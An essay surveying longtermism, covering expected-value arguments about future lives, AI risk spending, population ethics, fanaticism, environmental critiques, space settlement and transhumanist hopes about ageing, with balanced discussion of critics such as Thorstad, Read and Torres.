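The largest scenario that someone takes at all seriously dominates the expected number of future lives. A 0.01 percent chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate but repeat the calculation with 10^18 and 10^14, the latter based on the assumption that nobody ever leaves Earth.

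One objection to the second premise is that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions tend to last once reached, such as extinction, or permanent control of the world by a superintelligent AI or by a dictator who uses one to keep power. If people can change the odds of entering such a state, their effect on the future doesn't fade.

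For the third premise they compare a few ways of reducing risk with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their estimates of lives saved per $100 are:

| Use of the money | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
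| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If humanity stays on Earth, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. The estimate for AI safety assumes at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and supposes that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard evidence supports numbers like these. Still, the estimate would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to match it, so strong longtermism doesn't have to rely on settling space. But it does have to rely on a claim much harder to check than the number of stars, that money can reduce the risk from AI by a knowable amount.

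The argument also gives a life the same weight whenever it occurs. If welfare counted for 1 percent less with each year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the far future would hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this would defeat their argument. Few moral philosophers defend one, though, since the date of a pain doesn't change how much it hurts.

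### Survival, expansion and reflection

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and decisions, and they treat space settlement as one of several possible extensions. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction can accept the standard case without having an opinion about settling other galaxies.

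For maximalists, a safe, happy and permanent civilisation on Earth would be a terrible disappointment, because it would leave almost all of the reachable universe unused.

Others would postpone the decision. Ord and MacAskill have written about a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. The idea is attractive because people in the past were often confident and wrong about morality, and we probably are too.

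Maximalists have little reason to object to waiting a thousand years before settling space. If the delay loses less than a millionth of the reachable region, even a slight improvement in what civilisation eventually does with the rest would outweigh the loss. The more serious objection is practical, because somebody would have to stop impatient people from setting out early, and a world government able to hold everyone back that long could impose its own views instead of waiting for better ones.

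### Better futures

Preventing extinction does not guarantee a very good future. MacAskill, a longtermist, now thinks this problem deserves about as much attention as survival. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, expresses the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance that civilisation avoids a catastrophe this century and F is the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that is feasible.

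In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he supposes that S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, which is close to his own view. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would then raise expected value from 8 percent of the best feasible future to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

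The low value of F needs a defence because it implies that most futures people would call utopian fall far short. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. This society could still make a serious moral mistake without noticing, as slave-owning societies did. Its citizens might own digital minds that deserve rights, or correctly deny those minds rights but waste resources on them anyway. They might pursue pleasure when achievement and friendship matter more, or the reverse. If the value of a future is the product of several such factors, moderate failures compound. A future that scores 80 percent on each of ten factors reaches only 11 percent of the maximum (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

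MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system. On that scale, a civilisation that stayed in its own solar system would score close to zero, however well it treated its members.

This is hard to believe given what the percentages imply. If common-sense utopia has 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, then a gamble with an 11 percent chance of the best future and an 89 percent chance of extinction is a better prospect than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and add that it can be wrong to take a gamble on other people's behalf even if it has the higher expected value. But anyone who finds the comparison absurd has good reason to put F much higher. If F were 90 percent and S stayed at 80 percent, eliminating catastrophe would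 be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

The 36-fold figure also compares complete solutions, and nobody can completely solve either problem. MacAskill regards this as the main weakness of his case, because people know less about how to improve a distant civilisation than about how to prevent its extinction. He wants society to aim for "viatopia" rather than follow a blueprint. Viatopia is a state with little existential risk, many moral views and careful collective decisions, from which society could find its own way to a near-best future. A long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

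### If the danger never passes

Many longtermists think that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad, who also criticized the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion, argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second.

Suppose each century that civilisation survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every century, forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 10 percent to 9, raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. A civilisation that gets through this century can expect ten centuries in total, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.1), so the gain is:

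0.01 × 10v = 0.1v

The gain is the same for any constant risk. At 1 percent per century, civilisation can expect to last a hundred centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk would add only v, because later centuries would remain just as dangerous.

Now suppose that the risk is 10 percent this century and one in a million in each later century. A civilisation that survives this century can expect about a million more, so the same cut is worth:

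0.01 × 1,000,000v = 10,000v

The astronomical value therefore depends on risk falling in the future. Thorstad calls the prediction that it will fall the "time of perils" hypothesis. *High risk, low reward* concludes that this hypothesis is not well supported. People who accept it usually expect that settling other planets will spread the risk, or that superintelligent AI will guard against other dangers. Distance would help against asteroids and pandemics but much less against a hostile AI that could travel too.

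One reply, made in the forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, is that the risk may already be much lower. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. It also cites an economist who thinks the usual figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. But a lower constant risk doesn't change the 0.1v for a proportional cut. It matters only if a given amount of money can still remove the same number of percentage points when the total risk is lower.

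A better reply is that longtermists don't have to be confident that risk will fall. Even a 1 percent chance that risk drops to one in a million makes the cut worth about 100v, or a hundred centuries of civilisation. Growth also raises the value of the cut. If a civilisation expanded at the speed of light and its value grew with its volume, successive centuries might be worth v, 8v, 27v and so on, and the cut would be worth about 540v even if risk stayed at 10 percent.

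Thorstad's argument lowers the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude, and *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting three common errors lowers them further. This weakens the case for ranking risk reduction above everything else because of the vast future it would protect, whether or not that future involves other stars. Existential risk still matters because extinction would kill about eight billion people.

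### People who will never exist

Many people think we should make people happy but have no duty to create additional happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Since nobody suffers from never having been born, this view implies that an empty galaxy is no loss and that the calculation should exclude nearly all of Bostrom's 10^38 lives.

If we count only people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies that $100 spent on it would save about 0.008 lives on average, roughly a third as many as if it were spent on bednets. Extinction is then one serious concern among several. Bostrom reached the same conclusion for person-affecting utilitarians who expect nobody alive now to see the stars settled.

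However, the idea that creating people is neutral is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding a child leaves the value of the world unchanged, both outcomes with a child are exactly as good as having none, so they are equally good, which contradicts the assumption that one is better. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by saying that a world with the child and a world without are not comparable in value, but this gives less guidance about what to do.

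Greaves and MacAskill rely on a different reply. If a dictator or an AI system might take permanent control, a large population will exist whether or not that happens, and work done now could make those people's lives better. Most views about creating people count this benefit. The strictest ones don't, because almost any policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the better future would contain different people from the worse one. *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan 2022) discusses this difficulty for duties to the far future. But the same reasoning implies that cutting carbon emissions does nothing for anyone in 2200, and Greaves and MacAskill reasonably treat that as a reason to reject it.

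Neutrality is thus a strong objection to creating as many people as possible, but a weak objection to caring how future people fare. A common variant, the view that we must avoid creating miserable lives but need not create happy ones, is even worse for maximalists, because expanding across a galaxy would then risk great harm with no benefit to offset it.

Person-affecting views can also reverse the priority of safety over speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence would raise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then increase their expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If safety research reduces the danger over time, the best choice in his model is often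 to wait, but usually for less than ten years.

Bostrom adopts this perspective to explore its implications and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The 97 percent limit also depends on accepting a small chance of an immensely long life as fair compensation for almost certain death, and most patients would refuse an operation on those terms. His two papers still show that the acceptable delay depends heavily on whose lives count. A utilitarian who counts future lives should accept millions of years of delay for a little more safety, while one who counts only living people may not want to wait a decade.

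### The repugnant conclusion

The view that the population with the most total welfare is best faces a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each at a welfare level of 100. Slightly more than a trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would have a higher total, so the view ranks that population as better.

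Hyde (2023) criticises MacAskill for joining more than two dozen others in signing a statement that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The statement is easier to defend than it sounds because the alternatives also have ugly consequences. One alternative counts a life in favour of an outcome only if its welfare is above a critical level, say 10. Adding a trillion people at level 1 then makes the outcome worse, as intended. But adding one wretched person at level −50 lowers the total by 60, while adding ten people at level 1 lowers it by 90, so on this theory, adding the wretched life is better.

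Ordinary charities rarely have to choose between saving lives and improving them, since the two tend to go together. But a civilisation that could design minds and allocate the energy of whole galaxies would have to choose between a great many modest lives and far fewer splendid ones. The repugnant conclusion is therefore mainly a problem for maximalists, who cannot create "as much value as possible" without deciding how to count it. People who only want to prevent extinction can leave that decision to later generations.

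### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people on average, so expected value favours it, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such gambles, however small the chance.

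Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their main defence is that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. A series of gambles can start with a certain benefit and end with a minute chance of a gigantic one, with each gamble very slightly less likely to succeed than the last but offering a far larger prize. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must, somewhere in the series, refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a trivial drop in the odds.

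They add that the odds are often not so small. They guess that $1 billion would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is higher than the chance that a seat belt will save your life on a 500-mile drive. For a single donor, the chance is closer to one in ten billion, and they concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small.

This defence works for efforts to prevent extinction, at least those by governments, but not for maximalism. A chance of one in 10^20 that digital minds fill the Milky Way would contribute 10^25 expected lives, ten times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for all futures together. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 10^20 from one in 10^30, so the result of a calculation that includes such scenarios depends mostly on its author's guess at how likely they are.

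### Not knowing what helps

We may also have no idea whether an action will make the far future better or worse. A trip to the shops changes the timing of other people's days and eventually which people are born. Greaves and MacAskill think effects like these cancel out when we compare two trips, because we have no reason to expect more good from one than from the other.

Deliberate attempts to help are harder. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would not have thought of promoting science. They answer that we can only act on what we know, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to do harm as good. They also suggest funding research into what works, or investing money for later generations to spend, which can be worthwhile even if no direct project is worthwhile yet.

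Large numbers make this problem worse. If $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected trillion lives when it helps, then it saves a thousand lives overall if its good effects outweigh its bad ones by one part in a billion, and loses a thousand if the bad outweigh the good by the same margin. No evidence about AI policy is nearly that precise. Bostrom warns, for example, that a poorly implemented pause in AI development could do more harm than good. The objection applies to every version of longtermism, though less to a plan for keeping options open, which needs fewer guesses about what distant people will value. Longtermists have a less satisfying answer to it than to any other objection, and Greaves and MacAskill list it among the weakest points in their case.

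### Whether vast stakes could excuse harm

Moral arguments that use very large numbers can seem to permit almost anything. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even if humanity stays on Earth and the future holds 10^14 lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people. Someone who only maximised expected value could conclude that this reduction justified sacrificing up to a million people. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so a leader who claimed to have achieved it could never be proved wrong.

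The blog post *Against longtermism* similarly charges that the theory implies that we should ignore what happens to people over the next few centuries. This overstates the position in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper. They base their comparison on far-future benefits that people can get without net harm in the near future, and they deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

They also try not to base duties on value alone. They argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. Giving to one charity instead of another meets these conditions, but killing does not. They say that even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine.

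This is a good reply for people who accept such prohibitions. It does not restrain someone who follows Bostrom's one-line rule literally, and it is less secure if prohibitions can give way when enough is at stake, because a maximalist can always claim that more is at stake. A longtermist who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the next few million years faces the same temptation, with smaller stakes. Both are safest if they treat the prohibitions as fixed and distrust any calculation that recommends breaking them, since an error in the calculation is far more likely than a case where securing the galaxy really requires murder.

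## How the visions treat the natural world

Calculations about a vast future are based on the number of happy lives, and include forests, oceans and planets only as possible resources for those lives. But the main advocates also write about nature directly, and they disagree about it. Bostrom and Kurzweil mostly treat it as a supply of matter and energy. MacAskill emphasises the suffering of wild animals, while Ord thinks humanity may be the only species able to protect the rest of life.

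### What the texts say

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" opens by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms" while "our great common endowment of negentropy" (roughly, energy that can still do useful work) runs down. An endowment is wealth held for someone's use, so by using the word Bostrom treats starlight as property. Starlight matters to him because of the people it could support.

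Kurzweil seems to value the spread of intelligence for its own sake. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that intelligence will reorganise matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows, until the "dumb" matter of the universe becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". In *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003), an interviewer asked him whether expanding intelligence was an end in itself, and he answered, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." He also expects microscopic robots to clean up the pollution left by earlier industry, but he doesn't explain in the book's opening chapter how a rainforest would survive once the matter around it had been reorganised to compute.

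MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* asks whether the lives of wild animals are worth living. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, yet in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to replace her and her mate. If the others can feel anything, most have very short lives that end badly. MacAskill finds it plausible that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. If so, he says, the "dizzying conclusion" is that humanity's expansion has been good for wild animals, because it has left fewer of them.

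In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sees people as the main danger because their power has grown much faster than their wisdom. He doesn't think only humans have value, but they are the only beings we know of that can act for moral reasons. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life, and only a species with advanced technology could prevent that. So even someone who thinks nearly all value lies in the rest of the biosphere has a reason to want humanity to survive. This is a good argument for human survival but a much weaker one for human expansion, and humanity's survival wouldn't help the biosphere if humans wrecked it first.

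### Control over nature

The philosophers Rupert Read and Émile Torres made the best-known environmental attack on these ideas in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, their review of MacAskill's book. They argue that he treats control over nature as progress, underrates climate breakdown and assumes that economies can grow forever.

Read and Torres argue that the attempt to master nature has backfired. They say that people have already crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits scientists have proposed for keeping the global environment safe. In 2025, researchers reported that a seventh had been crossed. Read and Torres describe Bostrom's idea of technological maturity as the "total subjugation of nature".

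Bostrom's definition concerns what a civilisation is able to do, so one with nearly complete control over nature could still leave the Amazon alone. But "Astronomical Waste" counts unused starlight as a loss, and Kurzweil looks forward to using all the matter within reach. The charge is therefore fair to Bostrom and Kurzweil, but much less fair to Ord, who agrees with Read and Torres that human power has become dangerous.

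They also claim that MacAskill values only "technologically capable species" and would regard a biosphere without one as worthless. The passage they cite doesn't support this. MacAskill says that how bad human extinction would be may depend on whether another such species evolved afterwards. Someone can think losing all future civilisation would be terrible without thinking everything else is worthless.

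Read and Torres have a stronger case on wild animals. MacAskill suggests weighting animals' interests by their number of neurons, as a very rough guide. Read and Torres answer that a terrified animal's fear does not seem thousands of times less important than ours, and that an animal in a trap may suffer more because it can't understand that the pain will end. MacAskill's argument also depends on fish making up most wild animals by neuron count, since he thinks fish have particularly bad lives. Read and Torres say that fish predominate only because people have killed so many land animals. This is doubtful, because a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues found that fish now outweigh wild mammals about a hundredfold, and that wild mammals have declined only about sixfold since prehistory. Mammals have larger brains for their size, so the difference in neurons would have been smaller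 than the difference in weight.

Their conclusion that MacAskill "seems okay with abolishing" the wild goes too far. He calls his judgement about wild lives uncertain, and judging the past is not the same as proposing to remove the animals that remain. People who worry about wild suffering could instead support vaccination, such as the baits European governments used to protect foxes from rabies. Still, if wild lives were worse than nothing and only experience mattered, it would be hard to say why painlessly replacing a forest would be wrong. The evidence about what fish and their larvae feel is far too weak to justify anything so irreversible.

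*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a transhumanist reply to other critics, defends control more directly. Ćirković points out that the English countryside is largely a human creation and that travellers began to enjoy wild mountains only after roads, bridges and inns had made them safe. This is a fair warning against assuming that love of nature is independent of technology. However, it explains how visitors came to admire a waterfall, not whether the waterfall had any value before they arrived, and building a road through the Highlands alters nature far less than dismantling Mercury would.

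### Climate change in longtermist priorities

Longtermists rank climate change below some other threats. Muñoz-Sueiro's *Longtermism* cites Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, which are 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. It also quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse of global civilisation would be a "small misstep" for humanity if people recovered from it.

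Read draws harsher conclusions in *Earth vs. Futurism* (Resilience, 2022), writing that longtermists find the loss of 99 percent of the population "acceptable" if the survivors rebuild industry. Their actual claim, which goes back to Parfit, is that losing everyone would be much worse than losing 99 percent, because it would also prevent all later generations. That doesn't make the smaller disaster acceptable. Read also says that Bostrom dismissed any disaster short of the end of humanity's prospects as "mere ripples". Bostrom's phrase was callous, but it described past catastrophes, including the two world wars, rather than all such disasters.

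*Extinction of the human species* notes that existential risks also include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord counts climate change among these risks, and he has said that the effective altruism movement, from which longtermism grew, has strangely neglected it. He wants more research on warming above 6°C, which scientists rarely study.

The more serious problem is that ranking risks separately can hide how climate change increases the others. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks that preventing war between great powers might remove as much as a tenth of it. If climate change accounted for a twentieth of the total, by causing wars and weakening governments, that would be a risk of about 1 in 120, eight times his estimate of the direct risk. Nobody knows the true share, but even a small one could easily exceed the direct risk.

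MacAskill supports rapid decarbonisation and calls it a good model for longtermist action. Read and Torres object to one of his reasons, that survivors of a collapse of civilisation might need the remaining coal to rebuild. They think rebuilding with coal would repeat the mistakes that caused the collapse. But MacAskill's reasoning leads him to want the coal left in the ground now, as they do.

MacAskill is less convincing on extreme warming. In *What We Owe the Future*, he says that even 15°C of warming would not exceed the lethal limits for crops in most regions. But a crop can survive and still yield very little, and harvests also depend on water, pests and whether people can work outdoors. Read and Torres are therefore right that parts of this literature understate the danger of extreme warming, but wrong that it ignores climate change.

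None of this gives longtermists a reason to neglect smaller climate disasters, because a drought that kills a million people matters whether or not it affects the long-term future.

### The charge of endless growth

MacAskill doesn't think growth can be endless and, like Karnofsky, argues that it could not continue at today's rates for thousands more years. He still fears stagnation, because a civilisation might stop advancing after it could make engineered pathogens but before it had developed good defences against them. He compares such a civilisation to a climber without ropes who is safe only at the top of the cliff.

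Read objects to the word "stagnation" and asks whether ancient Greece was stagnant because its economy hardly grew. Read's *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?* suggests that the wisest long-term policy might be the "deliberate reduction of our techno-power", with small local farms and democratic control over which technologies people develop.

The comparison with Greece is a good reply to the idea that only growing societies flourish, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's argument about danger, because the Greeks could not engineer pathogens. A society that gave up the technology would still have the knowledge, and would need some way to stop everyone from using it. Ord adds that without advanced technology, natural disasters would probably end humanity within a few hundred thousand years. But that is a very long time, and the need to keep some technology doesn't justify growth in every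 decade until then.

### Whether growth can part from ecological damage

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with a story about a lake. Lily pads cover less than 1 percent of it, so the owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, uses nearly the same story. Kurzweil uses it to argue that people underestimate technology, while Meadows and colleagues use it to argue that a growing economy can look safe until shortly before it hits a limit.

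Meadows and her colleagues built a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. In their standard run, industry uses up cheap resources, and output and population collapse during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They avoided collapse in runs where they stopped the growth of both population and industry. In 2021, the analyst Gaya Herrington found that real data fitted two of the model's later scenarios about equally well. One ends in collapse, and the other, which assumes rapid technical progress, ends in a milder decline. The two scenarios had barely diverged by then, so we can't tell from the fit which is right.

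Supporters of degrowth, such as the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel, want rich countries to plan a reduction in their use of energy and materials. Ecomodernists, who published a manifesto in 2015, have a similar goal but argue that dense cities, intensive farming and abundant clean energy would let people live well on less land and leave more wild. The two groups disagree largely about decoupling, or how far prosperity can rise without ecological damage rising too. Decoupling is relative if damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if damage falls while the economy grows.

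Relative decoupling is common. The world extracts more than three times as much material as in 1970, while its economy has grown more than fourfold. Absolute decoupling also happens, at least for carbon. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80 percent. The fall is smaller if one counts the emissions from making the goods Britain imports.

The main difficulty with decoupling is speed. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and concluded that decoupling at the rates observed so far could not deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use and emissions. In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Hickel found that 11 of 36 rich countries had achieved absolute decoupling of carbon emissions, including those from imports, between 2013 and 2019. At that pace, those 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

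These studies refute both the claim that emissions can't fall while economies grow and the claim that growth will solve the problem by itself. They don't show how fast growth could be decoupled from emissions, because clean energy has become much cheaper and few governments have tried as hard as they could. Decoupling is also easier for some types of environmental damage than for others. Solar panels can replace coal almost completely, but the copper in motors and the land used for farming are harder to replace.

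Explosive growth would make the task far harder. If world output grew by 30 percent a year, damage per unit of output would have to fall by 23 percent a year (1 − 1/1.3) to keep total damage constant. Carbon emissions per unit of world output have fallen by around 2 percent a year. Growth in software might achieve the faster rate, since improving a program requires no extra metal. But if Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories doubled every year, their demand for metal would double too, unless each robot used less. AI might invent cleaner methods just as quickly, but someone would have to make sure that factories adopted them, and even perfectly clean factories on Earth would eventually reach the limit on waste heat.

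### Value without minds

These arguments reflect a dispute about what can be good or bad in itself. The philosopher Peter Singer and many utilitarians hold that only experience can be, so a whale matters because it can suffer, while a river or a species matters only for its effects on beings that can feel. Environmental ethics began largely as a rejection of this limit, or of the older view that only people count. The Conversation's *Is an ethic of biodiversity enough?* describes the field as a "bio-inclusive" perspective that insists on moral consideration for other species. The conservation anthology *Keeping the Wild* objects to the belief that the community of life is "merely a storehouse" of resources.

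The American forester Aldo Leopold gave the most influential version of the view that nature has value of its own in 1949. In his "land ethic", an action is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", which includes soils, waters, plants and animals. The philosopher Holmes Rolston III argued that a species also has value of its own, as a line of life that has continued for perhaps millions of years. On San Clemente Island, off California, wildlife agencies wanted to shoot about 2,000 feral goats to save three endangered kinds of plant. Rolston thought this was right, even though goats feel pain and plants don't. On a view that counts only experience, killing the goats is wrong unless saving the plants benefits people or other animals enough to outweigh the harm to the goats.

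In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every other living thing before he died. If he instead harmed no animal that can feel and burned only the last forest, most people would still think he did something wrong, although no one would ever miss the forest. Defenders of the experience-only view can say that we are reacting to his character, or that we can't picture the forest without imagining someone there to enjoy it. Both explanations are possible, so the case doesn't prove that forests have value in themselves. It does show that the experience-only view has a counterintuitive implication, as Rolston's view does if it permits a great deal of suffering for the sake of a plant.

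Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that a civilisation able to use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to forests and people. Maximalists who give even a little weight to Leopold's ethic therefore have a good reason to spare Earth. Deciding whether to spare other planets is harder.

### Mars and wilderness in space

Terraforming means changing a planet's air and temperature until life from Earth can survive there. Mars is the usual candidate, although Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards calculated in 2018 that the planet has too little accessible carbon dioxide to warm it much. Future engineers might bring in or manufacture other gases.

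If only experience counts, a lifeless Mars is valuable only for the knowledge, beauty and homes it can provide. On this view, terraforming is good if the new inhabitants have good lives, but someone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer should be wary of introducing them to Mars. Leopold's ethic gives little guidance on a planet with no living community to preserve. The NASA scientist Christopher McKay, who values life itself, favours bringing life to a dead Mars. If Mars has its own microbes, he would keep Earth's organisms out and alter the planet to help the native ones flourish. Rolston would go further and protect some lifeless places, such as great volcanoes and canyons, because nature has made something distinctive there.

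All these views support a careful search for life before anyone tries to change Mars. Microbes from Earth could destroy Martian life or make it impossible to tell which organisms came from Earth, and nobody could undo the mistake. Even people who see no value in a microbe would lose a chance to learn whether life began independently on Mars.

The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people should use no more than one eighth of the solar system's accessible resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose one eighth because an exponentially growing industry that has used that much is only three doublings away from using everything. At 3.5 percent growth a year, use doubles about every 20 years, so the first eighth might last 400 years but the rest would last only 60. At 30 percent, the rest would last about eight years. An eighth of the iron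 in the asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore. The limit makes sense even for people who see no value in wilderness, because it gives a growing economy time to slow down.

### Deudney's political objection

The political scientist Daniel Deudney doubts that anyone would keep such limits. In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, he argues that expansion into space has already made people less safe, because the rockets that opened space also carry nuclear warheads between continents. He thinks settling the solar system would make this worse. Colonies on small worlds could drop objects on planets more easily than planets could strike back. Rulers who controlled a colony's air supply could easily become tyrants, and settlers would slowly become alien to people on Earth, politically and perhaps biologically.

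A civilisation able to push asteroids away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Tabas, in *Are All Catastrophes Now Unnatural Catastrophes?*, cites a model in which an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits with the force of ten billion Hiroshima bombs. Natural impacts of that size happen roughly once in 100 million years, so even very rare misuse could pose a greater risk. If the chance of someone causing such an impact were one in a million a year, deliberate impacts would be a hundred times as likely as natural ones. The chance could be far lower, because steering a large asteroid onto a target would be harder than making it miss, and others might have years to notice and respond.

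Deudney wants governments to use space to study Earth and control weapons, but to put off large-scale settlement. Such a programme would suit many environmentalists, who already benefit from spaceflight. Tabas notes that NASA satellites provide much of what we know about melting ice, rising seas and lost habitats. He adds that leading environmentalists, including Stewart Brand and Paul Ehrlich, once supported the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies as a way to save Earth. Tabas thinks people can explore space without neglecting Earth, partly because early habitats would be too cramped and unpleasant to attract many settlers.

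That answers the worry about neglect better than the worry about war. Advocates of settlement reply to Deudney that colonies would spread the risk, but it would be a long time before any colony could survive without supplies from Earth, and colonies would fight in the wars he describes. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to hurry, even for people who hope to fill the galaxy, because they lose so little by waiting. It is a weaker reason never to go, because an agreement not to settle space would have to hold for as long as anyone could break it.

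## Death, enhancement and the comparison with religion

Many people who hope to rearrange the solar system also want to change the human body. They regard ageing, death, bodily need and limited intelligence as technical problems and expect AI to help solve them. Some philosophers object that the solutions would destroy much of what makes life good. Other critics study where these hopes came from and compare them with much older ones, such as the resurrection of the dead.

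### Ageing as a technical problem

Kurzweil thinks people alive today need only survive until medicine improves fast enough to keep them alive. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman describe three "bridges". Diet, drugs and supplements keep a careful person alive until biotechnology can slow ageing, and biotechnology keeps them alive until microscopic robots can repair the body from inside. People reach longevity escape velocity when medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach it around 2030.

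Past progress was much slower. Between 1840 and 2000, life expectancy for women in the longest-lived country of the day rose by about three months a year. In 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on AI transforming medicine. The tenfold acceleration of biology that Amodei expects would raise the gain from three months to two and a half years per year, which is more than enough. But much of the past gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and middle age, and that gain cannot be repeated. Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing itself in people, and a trial that could show this would take many years.

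Kurzweil also expects people to leave the body behind by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer by reproducing the brain's processes in detail. If the copying leaves the original person alive, however, that person still dies later. Kurzweil answers that tiny machines could replace neurons one at a time, so that no single replacement would end the person, yet the final result would be fully electronic. Gradual replacement makes uploading seem less like death, but many small changes can add up to a large one, so it does not answer Schneider's worry that the person would not survive.

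Uploading is one of the hopes of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) lists some of these limits, including short lives, weak memories, narrow senses and moods that good fortune rarely changes for long. He suggests that people may be as unable to imagine some very valuable ways of living as chimpanzees are to understand human ambitions or philosophy. Even so, these posthuman goods could already be among our values. Bostrom bases this on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it after thinking clearly and knowing it fully.

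Bostrom wants everyone to have access to these technologies, and treats the 150,000 people who die each day without that access as a reason to move quickly. He also says that painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with six billion similar people would be deeply wrong. This is hard to reconcile with judging outcomes by a simple count of happy lives, since the count would be the same after the replacement.

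Bostrom made his best-known case against ageing as a children's story. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon eats thousands of people a day, rising eventually to 100,000. The king spends a seventh of the economy on managing their delivery to the dragon, while his adviser on morality argues that being eaten gives life dignity. Bostrom took the adviser's phrases mostly word for word from Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. Engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, and the king weeps because they could have started years earlier.

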